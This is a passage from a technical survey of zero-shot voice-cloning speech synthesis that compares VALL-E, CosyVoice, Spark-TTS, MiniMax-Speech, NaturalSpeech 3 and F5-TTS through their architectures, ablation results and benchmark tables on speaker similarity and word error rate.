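Wang and colleagues published their tests of VALL-E in January 2023. They used 2.2 hours of LibriSpeech recordings, each 4 to 10 seconds long, by readers who were not in the training data. For each recording, VALL-E generated speech from the same text, using three seconds of a different recording by the same reader. The researchers ran the test three times and averaged the scores.

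| Speech | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.2% | 0.754 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 |
| VALL-E, continuing the test recording itself | 3.8% | 0.508 |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | 0.337 |

In the third row, the reference speech was the first three seconds of the test recording, and VALL-E generated the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to those three seconds of real speech.

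VALL-E closed more than half of the gap in speaker similarity between YourTTS and real speech. The comparison favoured VALL-E somewhat, because Wang and colleagues scored both systems against EnCodec's reconstruction of the reference speech. But VALL-E's lead of 0.243 is far larger than the 0.09 that this choice added to NaturalSpeech 3's score.

LibriSpeech was also a favourable test for VALL-E, because its recordings come from LibriVox, the volunteer audiobook project that supplied VALL-E's training data. Even so, VALL-E's word error rate was more than twice that of real speech. It sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, which VALL-E 2 was designed to correct.

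### Where the voice comes from

Wang and colleagues also removed inputs from each model to see what each input contributed. They tested the non-autoregressive model with first-codebook tokens from real recordings, so that errors by the autoregressive model could not affect the result. They then tested the whole system with and without reference speech for the autoregressive model, while the non-autoregressive model had it in both cases.

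| Source of the first codebook | Inputs to the model under test | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | No text or reference | 19.6% | 0.518 |
| Real recording | Text | 3.0% | 0.541 |
| Real recording | Text and reference | 2.8% | 0.732 |
| Autoregressive model | Text | 5.9% | 0.236 |
| Autoregressive model | Text and reference | 5.9% | 0.585 |

Both models need the reference speech, but removing it from the autoregressive model does more harm. Without it, that model starts in a randomly sampled voice, and the first codebook, which it generates, already fixes much of the voice. Similarity fell to 0.236, below YourTTS's 0.337, even though the non-autoregressive model still had all eight codebooks of the reference speech.

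VALL-E lost most of its speaker similarity when generating the first-codebook tokens. With the true tokens, the non-autoregressive model scored 0.732, almost as high as the score for pairs of real recordings. With generated tokens, it scored 0.585. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the true tokens also contain the speaker's own delivery of that sentence.

Chen and colleagues repeated these tests in 2024 with VALL-E 2 and found much the same pattern. Without reference speech for the autoregressive model, similarity on LibriSpeech fell from 0.639 to 0.169. The word error rate rose from 1.9% to 2.8%, perhaps because the reference narrows the range of possible readings. The non-autoregressive model also needed the text, even though the autoregressive model had already used it, and without the text the word error rate was 10.0%.

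An experiment on a newer model suggests why the opening of a sentence matters so much. In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a small autoregressive system that compresses the reference speech into eight vectors. They kept the speech generated so far fixed, swapped the reference, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next first-codebook token changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.199 during the first 0.4 seconds of speech and 0.015 after four seconds.

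By that point, the model was taking the voice almost entirely from its own earlier output, so a poor match at the start would tend to persist. The experiment used only 18 texts and an early version of the model. VALL-E also keeps every token of the reference speech available throughout, which may weaken the effect.

Relying on generated speech alone is risky over longer texts. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish system that generates speech for long texts in chunks. Conditioning each chunk on the end of the previous one reduced word errors, but speaker similarity dropped by 0.058 to 0.074 and the voice drifted from chunk to chunk. The developers went back to conditioning every chunk on the original recording.

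### How much reference speech helps

Wang and colleagues used the VCTK dataset to test how longer reference speech affects speaker similarity scores. VALL-E had not trained on any of VCTK's 108 speakers, while YourTTS had trained on 97 of them.

| Speech | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.620 |
| VALL-E | 0.382 | 0.423 | 0.484 |
| YourTTS | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.394 |

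VALL-E's speaker similarity score rose by 0.102 when the reference was lengthened from 3 to 10 seconds, while the score for YourTTS, which reduces the reference to a single embedding, rose by 0.037. The score for real recordings also rose by 0.074, although no cloning was involved. The verification model is probably more accurate with longer recordings, which would account for part of VALL-E's gain. VALL-E still improved relative to real recordings, from 70% of their score at 3 seconds to 78% at 10.

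For the 11 speakers that neither system had trained on, VALL-E scored 0.389, 0.380 and 0.414, so its scores did not rise steadily. Wang and colleagues write that VALL-E's lead over YourTTS was larger in this fairer comparison. The lead did grow at 3 seconds, from 0.025 to 0.058, but at 10 seconds it shrank from 0.090 to 0.070. With so few speakers, neither change is strong evidence.

Longer reference speech can also make the output worse. Chen and colleagues retrained the original VALL-E on a similar set of audiobooks and tested it on VCTK. As the reference speech lengthened from 3 to 10 seconds, the model's speaker similarity score rose from 0.430 to 0.533, but its word error rate also rose from 2.4% to 5.8%. Listeners' similarity ratings fell from 4.32 to 3.50 out of 5, while their ratings for real recordings rose from 4.47 to 4.74.

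Chen and colleagues suggest that very long sequences cause attention errors, in which the model loses its place in the text. Listeners may have marked down the garbled speech, or a longer sample of the real voice may have made differences easier to hear. The 10-second rating is uncertain by 0.49 either way, but the drop is larger than that.

Later systems differ widely in how much reference speech they can use:

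- For the audio-video generator in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity levelled off at about 4 seconds.
- *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports listener ratings of similarity on VCTK that rose from 3.87 with 2 seconds to 4.02 with 6, and then barely changed at 8.
- Ma and colleagues measured a steady rise in speaker similarity, from 0.378 with 3 seconds to 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24, although their model always compresses the reference into eight vectors.
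- Alania-2 improved up to 20 or 30 seconds when it used the recording only as a reference. At 60 seconds it got 47% of characters wrong. When it had to continue the recording, as VALL-E does, its output was already unusable at 20 seconds.

Three seconds of reference speech is enough for a recognisable copy of a voice, but many systems do better with more. The upper limit on its length depends on the model and can be quite low for continuation.

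### Emotion, echo and accent

VALL-E copies echo and emotion from the reference speech as well as the voice. YourTTS, by contrast, produces clean speech from a recording with an echo. VALL-E reproduces emotion even though Wang and colleagues never trained it on recordings labelled by emotion.

Both effects follow from the training. The speaker's voice, the speaker's manner and the sound of the room usually change little over 10 to 20 seconds of an audiobook, and EnCodec's tokens encode all three. Training teaches the model to continue whatever stays constant, and nothing in that training separates the speaker from the surroundings. Wang and colleagues add that VALL-E's training recordings covered a wider range of acoustic conditions than YourTTS's.

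The evidence that VALL-E copies a speaker's style and acoustic surroundings is a set of audio samples, without scores. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* web page has one sentence spoken in five styles (angry, sleepy, neutral, amused and disgusted) and four conversational sentences that reproduce the acoustic surroundings of the reference recording. The samples show that VALL-E can copy both, but not how often it succeeds.

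Ma and colleagues measured how well their own system copies a manner of speaking. They used recordings of people reading the same passage normally, fast, slowly and in a high pitch as references, and kept the speaker embedding fixed. New sentences were 7.0% shorter with the fast reference than with the normal one, and 13.4% longer with the slow reference. The high-pitched reference raised their pitch by about six semitones, or half an octave. Their system compresses the reference instead of continuing it, so these figures do not apply to VALL-E, but they confirm that a system can copy pace and pitch from a reference separately from the speaker's identity.

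A poor recording can affect the words as well as the sound. In tests of Alania-2, background noise 12 decibels quieter than the speech made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words.

VALL-E was less successful with accents. On VCTK, whose speakers have many different accents, listeners rated VALL-E's similarity to the speaker at 3.81 out of 5, against 4.29 for real recordings. The gap was much smaller on LibriSpeech, at 4.38 against 4.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their training data, audiobook readings with little variety of accent. A model trained on few examples of an accent has little basis for predicting how someone with that accent would pronounce the next word, and will tend towards pronunciations that are more common in its training data.

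The 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 did almost as well with 10,000 hours of training speech as with 50,000. On VCTK, its speaker similarity kept improving as they added data, which they attribute to the greater variety of voices. But neither team reported scores for individual accents, and VCTK also differs from audiobooks in its recording conditions and shorter sentences.

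## How CosyVoice and Spark-TTS separate the voice from the words

In VALL-E, the first codebook's tokens carry the words, the delivery and much of the voice, so one model has to predict all three at once. In CosyVoice and Spark-TTS, the language model mainly determines the words and rhythm, which it outputs as semantic tokens, and a later part of the system supplies most of the voice. That part is a flow-matching stage in CosyVoice and, in Spark-TTS, the codec's decoder, which takes the voice from 32 global tokens.

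### CosyVoice's language model

CosyVoice's language model works on a single sequence, which Du and colleagues write as

$$[\,S,\; v,\; y_1, \dots, y_U,\; T,\; \mu_1, \dots, \mu_L,\; E\,]$$

$S$ and $E$ mark the start and end of the sequence, and $T$ marks the change from text to speech. The speaker embedding $v$ comes from a ready-made speaker-verification model. The vectors $y_1$ to $y_U$ represent the text, which CosyVoice splits into common groups of letters instead of phonemes, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_L$ are the semantic tokens. The training loss covers only the speech tokens and the end marker, because the model always receives the text and the embedding as input.

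To clone a voice in the same language, CosyVoice continues the reference speech, as VALL-E does. It therefore needs a transcript of that speech, which a person or a speech recogniser can supply. The continuation mostly carries over pace, rhythm and emotion, because the reference's semantic tokens contain little of the timbre.

CosyVoice 2 uses a simpler sequence, with text and speech tokens but no speaker embedding. In *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the pace of its speech by removing or repeating some of the reference's tokens before the language model received them. Removing tokens made the speech faster, and repeating them made it slower. The control worked best when the edited sequence was between half and twice its original length. Below 40% the speech became unintelligible, and stretching the sequence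 beyond three times its length made little further difference.

### From tokens to a spectrogram

The flow-matching stage starts with a grid of random noise the same size as the mel spectrogram it produces, and moves every cell towards its final value in small steps.

Write $X_0$ for the noise, $X_1$ for a real spectrogram from the training data, and $t$ for progress from 0 to 1. The path between them is

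$$X_t = (1 - (1-\sigma)t)\,X_0 + t\,X_1$$

where $\sigma$ is a small constant. At $t = 0$ the grid is pure noise. At $t = 1$ it is the real spectrogram with a trace of noise left over, and in between it is a weighted mixture of the two. The direction of travel is the same at every point of the path:

$$\frac{dX_t}{dt} = X_1 - (1-\sigma)\,X_0$$

Suppose a cell's noise value is 2, its true value is 10 and $\sigma$ is zero. At $t = 0.25$ the cell holds $0.75 \cdot 2 + 0.25 \cdot 10 = 4$, and its speed is 8 at every $t$. During training, the network receives the mixture and the value of $t$, and learns to predict that speed. When it generates speech there is no true spectrogram, so the system starts from fresh noise, moves the grid's values a small step in the predicted direction, and repeats.

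The early steps are harder because a grid of noise contains no information about the spectrogram it should become. Du and colleagues therefore replace $t$ with $1 - \cos(\pi t/2)$, which puts more of the steps near the start. With ten steps, the first covers about 1% of the path and the last about 16%.

Noise alone could turn into any speech, so the network also receives the speaker embedding, the semantic tokens and part of a spectrogram to get the right words in the right voice. In training, that part is the opening of the real recording, with everything after a random point set to zero, and the network fills in the rest. In cloning, the spectrogram of the reference speech replaces the opening, and the new tokens follow the reference's tokens. This stage therefore also continues a recording, but it produces the whole continuation in parallel. The reference spectrogram also carries the sound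 of the room and microphone into the clone.

CosyVoice strengthens the influence of these inputs with classifier-free guidance. In a random 20% of training cases, Du and colleagues withhold all three, so the network also learns to make spectrograms of speech in general. At each step of generation, the system combines a prediction made with the inputs, $u_{\text{with}}$, and one made without them, $u_{\text{without}}$:

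$$u = (1+\beta)\,u_{\text{with}} - \beta\,u_{\text{without}}$$

The guidance strength $\beta$ is 0.7. If the network predicts a speed of 4 for a cell with the inputs and 2 without them, the system uses $1.7 \cdot 4 - 0.7 \cdot 2 = 5.4$. This adds 70% of the difference between the two predictions to the prediction with the inputs. The result follows the requested words and voice more closely than it would without guidance. Confucius4-TTS, a 2026 system, still uses this formula at the same strength.

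Du and colleagues trained small versions of CosyVoice on 585 hours of English audiobooks, changing only the tokens. Replacing HuBERT's speech tokens with their own cut the word error rate from 7.4% to 5.1%, and replacing phonemes with groups of letters cut it further to 3.9%. Speaker similarity was 0.6785 in all three versions, which fits the idea that the voice comes from outside the tokens. However, separately trained systems rarely agree to four digits, so the figure calls for some caution.

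Wang and colleagues' method for controlling emotion word by word relies on the same split. They give the language model emotional recordings of one person and give the flow-matching stage a recording of someone else, whose voice the finished speech takes on. The tokens may still carry a little information about the first speaker, so Wang and colleagues try to take all the emotional recordings for a sentence from one person.

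### Cloning across languages

With continuation, the language model can carry the reference's prosody into another language, so an English sentence may take on the prosody of a Chinese reference. CosyVoice avoids this by leaving the reference's text and tokens out of the language model's input. The model receives the speaker embedding, a label for the target language and the new text. The flow-matching stage still receives the embedding and the reference spectrogram, so the new speech keeps the reference's timbre.

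VALL-E could not do the same, because without the reference its autoregressive model starts in a random voice. In CosyVoice, the clone loses only the pace and emotion of the reference, except for whatever the embedding retains. This mode also needs no transcript.

The table shows character error rates for Chinese and word error rates for English on CV3-Eval, a test set that Alibaba released with CosyVoice 3. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published the first three columns in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, and these include their own system, also from Alibaba. The last column comes from *Confucius4-TTS*, by the Chinese company NetEase Youdao.

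| Reference and new speech | CosyVoice 2 | CosyVoice 3 | Qwen3-TTS | Confucius4-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 13.5% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 48.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Korean to Chinese | 7.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Chinese to English | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Japanese to English | 17.1% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Korean to English | 11.2% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

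CosyVoice 2 got almost half the characters wrong when it generated Chinese speech from a Japanese reference. A likely cause is that Japanese uses many Chinese characters but pronounces them differently. *IndexTTS 2.5 Technical Report* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this overlap as a source of confusion between languages. According to *Confucius4-TTS*, the test gave CosyVoice 2 the transcript of the reference, so the model had Japanese text directly before the Chinese sentence. In the same Japanese-to-Chinese test, OmniVoice, which also had a transcript, got 52.6% of characters wrong, while VoxCPM2, which had none, got 4.2% wrong. But a transcript isn't always harmful, since CosyVoice 3 also had one and got 6.9% wrong.

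That figure is more than twice the 3.1% that Hu and colleagues give for CosyVoice 3, and other results also differ between reports. *Confucius4-TTS* gives CosyVoice 2's error rates for English speech as 17.1%, 11.2% and 13.1%. These are Hu and colleagues' figures shifted by one row, probably because of a copying error. For Japanese speech from Chinese references, Hu and colleagues measured 8.4% for the version of Qwen3-TTS in the table, while Li and colleagues measured 36.1% for Qwen3-TTS on the same benchmark. Differences in scoring or cloning mode might explain part of the gap. The newer systems are clearly much better than CosyVoice 2, but how they rank against each other is uncertain.

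Error rates also don't measure how well a clone keeps the speaker's voice in another language. The Confucius4-TTS team had fluent speakers rank six systems, without knowing which was which, on English, Korean and Japanese speech generated from Chinese references and on Chinese speech generated from English references. The team's own system came first for similarity of timbre in all four languages, but for authentic pronunciation it came first only in Chinese. VoxCPM2 ranked above it in English, and a system from ElevenLabs ranked above it in Korean and Japanese.

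Li and colleagues compared three ways to specify the language for the model: markers around the text, a language vector attached to every text token, and an instruction before the sentence. The vectors gave the highest speaker similarity in all four languages tested, with the largest lead in Japanese (0.745, against 0.672 for markers and 0.667 for instructions). They also gave the fewest word errors in Chinese, English and Spanish, though instructions did better in Japanese. But the vectors require another program to identify the language of each token first.

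### Spark-TTS: one language model and a decoder

The language model in Spark-TTS is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a text model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, which the Spark-TTS team adapted to speech. Write $x$ for the text, $g$ for the 32 global tokens and $o_t$ for the semantic token at step $t$. In cloning, the model computes

$$p(o \mid x, g) = \prod_t p(o_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, x, g)$$

BiCodec extracts the global tokens from the reference speech, and both the language model and the decoder receive them. For five seconds of new speech, the language model generates 250 semantic tokens, while VALL-E takes 375 autoregressive steps.

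Spark-TTS can also create a voice without reference speech. The user chooses a gender, one of five pitch levels and one of five speeds. The language model uses these labels to generate exact values for the average pitch and syllables per second, then the 32 global tokens, and finally the semantic tokens. The user can also set the exact values. For a male voice, "high" means an average pitch from 211 to 250 on the mel scale, and "fast" English means 4.8 to 5.5 syllables per second.

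In cloning, the global tokens describe a particular person, whereas in voice creation the model generates them. Many voices fit the same three labels, so two runs can produce different speakers. The same language model performs both tasks because the team turned each training recording into two examples, one with the global tokens as input and one with the labels as input and the global tokens as part of the output.

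In the Spark-TTS paper, Wang and colleagues report that 99.8% of created voices had the requested gender. They checked this with the same classifier that had labeled gender in much of the training data, so the test would miss any mistakes the model had learned from the classifier.

Other systems accept descriptions in ordinary language. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a version of CosyVoice on 101 hours of speech with descriptions of the speaker, such as "a mysterious, elegant dancer", and left the speaker embedding out of its language model. Qwen3-TTS also has versions that create voices from descriptions.

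### Why Spark-TTS copies voices less closely

Spark-TTS produces clear speech but does not match voices as well as two-stage systems. On a widely used English test, its clones scored 0.584 for speaker similarity, against 0.652 for CosyVoice 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that autoregressive sampling makes the speaker vary from run to run. They also mention that the global and semantic tokens are not fully separated.

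These two explanations are linked because, in cloning, the global tokens come straight from the reference, so sampling can affect the voice only through the semantic tokens. If those tokens contained nothing about the speaker, sampling would change the delivery but not the timbre. To move towards this, the team propose altering the pitch or the formants (the resonances of the vocal tract, which help give a voice its timbre) in the input to the semantic tokeniser. The semantic tokens would then be a poor guide to the speaker's voice, so the decoder would have to rely on the global ones.

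A larger language model would probably not solve the problem. Llasa, another system without a flow-matching stage, scored 0.572 with one billion parameters, 0.579 with three billion and 0.574 with eight billion. The decoder may matter more, because BiCodec's decoder receives the global tokens as a single combined vector, while CosyVoice's flow-matching stage can use the whole spectrogram of the reference. The Spark-TTS paper does not test this explanation.

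### Learned speaker encoders

Continuation needs an accurate transcript of the reference speech, and recordings found online often lack one, especially in less common languages and dialects. Several recent systems avoid this requirement by returning to the speaker encoder, which in 2018 lost much of the voice. These systems train the encoder together with the language model instead of using one already trained for speaker verification.

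*MiniMax-Speech* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, explains the change. Speaker verification has a different goal from speech synthesis and often uses different training data. A verification model should give the same answer whether a person sounds cheerful or tired, so it may learn to ignore details that a TTS model could use. In joint training, errors in predicting speech tokens are used to adjust both the speaker encoder and the language model, so the encoder learns to keep information that improves the predictions. It also trains on every language in the data, 32 in MiniMax's case.

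During training, MiniMax-Speech and Confucius4-TTS take the reference and the target from different recordings of the same person. If both came from the same recording, the encoder could help the language model by passing on information about the words, which would be useless in cloning. With different recordings, the encoder helps most by capturing what the two recordings have in common.

*MiniMax-Speech* uses "zero-shot" only for cloning from untranscribed speech. It calls VALL-E's method "one-shot" because the recording and its transcript give the model a worked example. Most other papers call both methods zero-shot.

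Three of the systems can clone a voice with or without a transcript of the reference speech, and their developers tested both modes on the same English test set. With a transcript, the language model also receives the reference's speech tokens.

| System | Similarity with transcript | Similarity without | Word error rate with transcript | Word error rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucius4-TTS | 0.715 | 0.700 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
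| MiniMax-Speech | 0.738 | 0.692 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Spark-TTS | 0.584 | 0.474 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

In all three systems, leaving out the reference transcript made the speech clearer but less like the speaker. According to *MiniMax-Speech*, the speech is clearer because the language model can generate a rhythm that suits the new sentence instead of continuing the rhythm of the reference. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that listeners found this speech more natural.

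*Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) argues that a single embedding keeps only a coarse speaker identity and loses local timbre and prosody. The scores for Spark-TTS support this more than those for Confucius4-TTS. Without a transcript, Spark-TTS's score fell sharply, while Confucius4-TTS's fell only slightly, and in Chinese hardly at all (from 0.766 to 0.765). This is probably because Confucius4-TTS's flow-matching stage receives the reference spectrogram with or without a transcript, so it has the details missing from the language model's coarse summary.

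A flow-matching stage given the reference's spectrogram usually receives the matching speech tokens as well. Confucius4-TTS replaces those tokens with a learned placeholder vector, so its flow-matching stage can use the reference's sound without tokens or a transcript for it. This stage also gets a second speaker embedding, from an ordinary speaker-verification model, so the newer encoder has replaced the older kind only in the language model.

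### What the reference must contain

| System | What the user supplies | Length of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, same language | Recording and transcript | Brief |
| CosyVoice, across languages | Recording | Brief |
| Spark-TTS | Recording; a transcript improves similarity | Variable |
| MiniMax-Speech | Recording; a transcript improves similarity | Variable |
| Qwen3-TTS | Recording; a transcript better preserves prosody | 3 seconds |
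| IndexTTS 2.5 | Recording; a second one can set the emotion | Variable; up to 25 seconds in training |
| Confucius4-TTS | Recording; a transcript improves similarity | Short |

A speaker encoder accepts a recording of any length, so these systems have no inherent minimum length for the reference speech. Whether three seconds is enough depends on how much of the speaker's voice the recording captures.

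IndexTTS 2.5 takes the separation furthest, because it can copy the timbre from one recording and the emotion from another. It inherits this ability from its predecessor, which was built at the Chinese video platform Bilibili. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier model in *IndexTTS2*. One encoder computes a speaker vector from the first recording, and another computes an emotion vector from the second. The language model receives the sum of the two vectors, while the flow-matching stage uses only the first recording.

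The emotion vector must not carry the second speaker's voice. During training, a classifier is trained to identify the speaker from the emotion vector, while a technique called gradient reversal adjusts the emotion encoder to make the classifier fail. The encoder can still keep emotion and rhythm, which the language model needs to predict the speech tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained this part on 135 hours of emotional speech by 361 people.

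That emotional speech was only in Chinese and English, but IndexTTS 2.5 can transfer emotion to other languages. Li and colleagues used an emotion-recognition model to measure how closely the emotion in its output matched the reference. IndexTTS 2.5 scored 0.922 in Spanish and 0.896 in Japanese, compared with 0.831 and 0.844 for CosyVoice 3. Its speaker similarity was slightly lower than CosyVoice 3's in both languages.

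Qwen3-TTS has moved partly in the opposite direction. One version keeps CosyVoice's arrangement, with 25 tokens per second and a flow-matching stage. The other produces 12.5 frames per second with 16 tokens in each. The first token in each frame mainly carries the content, and the other 15 carry acoustic detail, including the voice. A small convolutional decoder can turn all 16 tokens into audio without flow matching or a speaker embedding of its own. The language model still uses a learned speaker encoder, but it also has to generate the sound of the voice, as VALL-E does.

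## NaturalSpeech 3 and generation without a fixed order

VALL-E, CosyVoice and Spark-TTS all generate at least some of their speech tokens one at a time, from the start of the sentence to the end. NaturalSpeech 3 instead fills in tokens all over the sentence, in several passes. It learned from the same 60,000 hours of audiobooks as VALL-E, so it is a good test of whether voice cloning depends on generating tokens from start to end.

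### FACodec

NaturalSpeech 3's codec, FACodec, turns each second of speech into 80 frames. Each frame has six tokens from codebooks of 1,024 entries: one for prosody, two for content (the phonemes) and three for acoustic detail. At 10 bits per token, that makes $80 \times 6 \times 10 = 4{,}800$ bits per second, compared with 6,000 for EnCodec in VALL-E. A separate network converts the whole recording into a single vector for timbre. The decoder adds the prosody, content and detail vectors of each frame, then uses the timbre vector to adjust the result.

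A codebook labelled "prosody" can still contain other information, so Ju and colleagues combined four methods to separate the different kinds of information. In one, the codec reduces each vector to eight numbers before matching it to the nearest codebook entry, which leaves little room for unnecessary information.

During training, small supervised networks predict the pitch from the prosody code, the phoneme from the content codes and the speaker's identity from the timbre vector, so each part has to contain the information predicted from it.

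Training uses gradient reversal, which IndexTTS2 later used for emotion, to keep unwanted information out of each part. One classifier predicts phonemes from the prosody code, another predicts pitch from the content codes, and others predict both phonemes and pitch from the detail codes. A further classifier predicts the speaker from the sum of all three parts. The encoder is trained to make these predictions fail.

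The detail codes have no training target of their own, and Ju and colleagues found that they tended to pick up unwanted content and prosody. They therefore removed the detail codes at random during training, so that the decoder had to learn to rebuild speech from prosody, content and timbre alone, though at lower quality.

Voice conversion shows how well the separation works. Ju and colleagues replaced the timbre vector of one person's recording with another person's and decoded the result. Speaker similarity to the second person was 0.86 and the word error rate was 3.5%, compared with 0.87 and 4.8% for the best specialised system. With wider codes, similarity fell to 0.73, and the voice sounded like a blend of the two people. These scores come from a different verification model than the others in this section, so 0.86 does not mean that conversion copies a voice better than NaturalSpeech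 3's full system.

### Filling in masked tokens

NaturalSpeech 3 first generates a duration for every phoneme and repeats the phoneme for that number of frames. This fixes the length of the sentence and the position of every sound. The model then generates the prosody, content and detail tokens, in that order, and each stage can use the results of the earlier ones. It does not generate timbre, because the decoder takes the timbre vector from the reference speech.

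Each stage works by masked generation, also called discrete diffusion. In training, the model receives a sequence in which a special mask token hides a random share of the real tokens. It learns to minimise

$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}}, r, C)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_{\text{visible}}$ the tokens still showing, $r$ the matching tokens of the reference speech, and $C$ the stretched-out phonemes and any properties already generated. Unlike an autoregressive model, this one can use tokens on both sides of a gap.

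To generate speech, the model starts with everything hidden except the reference. In each round it draws a token for every hidden position, keeps the ones it gave the highest probability and hides the rest again. The share that stays hidden is $\sin(\pi t/2)$, where $t$ falls from 1 to 0. Five seconds of speech has 400 prosody tokens. With four rounds evenly spaced in $t$, the model keeps 31 of them in the first round, then 87, 129 and 153. The model keeps the fewest tokens in the first round, when it has the least context, and it can fit later tokens to earlier ones, which a single pass would not allow.

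The whole process takes 60 passes through the network, regardless of sentence length. In a test by Ju and colleagues, NaturalSpeech 3 needed 0.30 seconds of computing per second of speech, while their reproduction of VALL-E needed 4.5. Cutting every stage to one round lowered speaker similarity only from 0.67 to 0.66, but predicted quality fell from 4.30 to 4.01. The timbre vector and the durations apparently reduce the harm from using only one round.

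### How well it clones

The main test used three seconds of reference speech and one LibriSpeech sentence from each of 40 speakers. Voicebox is another non-autoregressive system, based on flow matching.

| Speech | Speaker similarity | Word error rate | CMOS | SMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.68 | 1.94% | +0.08 | 3.85 |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | 0.67 | 1.81% | 0.00 | 4.01 |
| Voicebox | 0.64 | 2.03% | -0.23 | 3.69 |
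| VALL-E, reproduced | 0.47 | 6.11% | -0.60 | 3.46 |

NaturalSpeech 3 came very close to real speech on all four measures, but the claim that its speech is clearer than real recordings is weak. A stronger speech recogniser got 1.13% of NaturalSpeech 3's words wrong, compared with 0.68% for real recordings, and elsewhere the paper gives NaturalSpeech 3's error rate as 1.94%. The listening tests were also small, with 12 judges and 10 or 20 sentences. In a later test in the MaskGCT paper, NaturalSpeech 3 scored slightly higher than real recordings for naturalness, by 0.16 ± 0.14.

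Ju and colleagues also varied the amount of training speech and the size of the model, and tested the results on 30 internal clips.

| Parameters | Hours of training speech | Speaker similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1,000 | 0.64 | 3.94% |
| 500 million | 60,000 | 0.72 | 3.03% |
| 500 million | 200,000 | 0.73 | 2.11% |
| 1 billion | 200,000 | 0.78 | 1.71% |

Increasing the training data from 60,000 to 200,000 hours mostly reduced word errors, while doubling the model size made the voice more similar to the reference. Even with 1,000 hours of training data, the model copied voices fairly well, perhaps because FACodec supplies the timbre and the generator does not have to learn it.

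### Separating the codec from the order

NaturalSpeech 3 differs from VALL-E in both its codec and its generation order. Ju and colleagues built an autoregressive variant that helps separate the effects of these two differences. It is a version of VALL-E that generates FACodec's prosody tokens one by one, then the content and detail tokens in parallel. They also built a version of NaturalSpeech 3 that uses SoundStream tokens, which are not separated into prosody, content and detail. With the two original designs, these variants give four combinations of codec and generation order, all tested on LibriSpeech.

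| Generator | SoundStream tokens | FACodec tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (VALL-E) | Similarity 0.47, word errors 6.1% | Similarity 0.57, word errors 5.6% |
| Masked (NaturalSpeech 3) | Similarity 0.55, word errors 2.5% | Similarity 0.67, word errors 1.8% |

FACodec raised similarity by 0.10 to 0.12, and masked generation raised it by 0.08 to 0.10. Nearly all of the reduction in word errors came with the change of generator. But the two generators differ in more than generation order. NaturalSpeech 3 also uses classifier-free guidance, which accounts for about 0.03 of its similarity score, and explicit durations, which probably account for many of the avoided word errors. The comparison does show that a model can clone a voice without generating speech from left to right.

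### The trade between the two orders

Ju and colleagues attribute both the greater variety of autoregressive speech and its greater number of errors partly to timing. An autoregressive model sets the timing as it generates speech, so two readings of a sentence can differ in rhythm, but it can also skip or repeat words. A model that sets the number of frames for each phoneme in advance is much less likely to make these errors, and it can generate all the frames in parallel.

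Explicit durations also have drawbacks. Developers need to know when each phoneme starts and ends in the training speech, and need a good way to predict durations for new speech. In NaturalSpeech 3, hiding the reference's durations from the duration generator lowered speaker similarity from 0.67 to 0.61 and raised the word error rate from 1.9% to 2.8%, so a speaker's timing seems to be part of what the system copies. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaskGCT* that predicting a duration for each phoneme also makes speech more standardised. *DLLM-TTS* (2026) still lists the need for durations, aligned training data and multi-stage designs as the usual drawbacks of parallel generation.

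Many systems are not purely one or the other. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) treats two-stage systems like CosyVoice as a separate, hybrid type.

### F5-TTS: only the total length

*F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) dropped phoneme durations. The model uses flow matching to generate a whole mel spectrogram in parallel. Its text input is plain letters, padded with filler symbols to the length of the spectrogram, and it has to infer which letters belong to which frames. In training, it receives the full text and a spectrogram with 70% to 100% of the frames hidden, and it learns to restore the hidden frames. For cloning, the reference speech is the visible part.

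The model still has to know the total length. F5-TTS estimates it from the reference:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $D$ is duration and $n$ the number of characters. In the earlier example, the woman took three seconds to say "My sister lives above the bakery on the corner", which has 46 characters with spaces. "The train leaves at noon" has 24, so F5-TTS would allow $3 \cdot 24/46 \approx 1.57$ seconds. The reference transcript therefore has two uses, as *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* points out: it is part of the text the model receives, and it sets the length.

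E2 TTS, an earlier system, had shown that padded text could work, but the system was unreliable. When Chen and colleagues trained a small version on Mandarin, it got more than half the text wrong in 7% of the test sentences, and generating several attempts did not help. They fixed this mainly by passing the letters through a few extra layers before combining them with the sound. They also placed more of the flow-matching steps near the start, by default on the same schedule as CosyVoice.

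To show why the early steps matter, the F5-TTS researchers mixed a little of the reference recording into the starting noise and asked for a different sentence. The model generated the requested sentence with the new schedule but repeated the words of the reference with evenly spaced steps. On an English test, F5-TTS had a word error rate of 1.8% and a speaker similarity of 0.67, compared with 3.4% and 0.64 for CosyVoice.

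### MaskGCT: the closest controlled test

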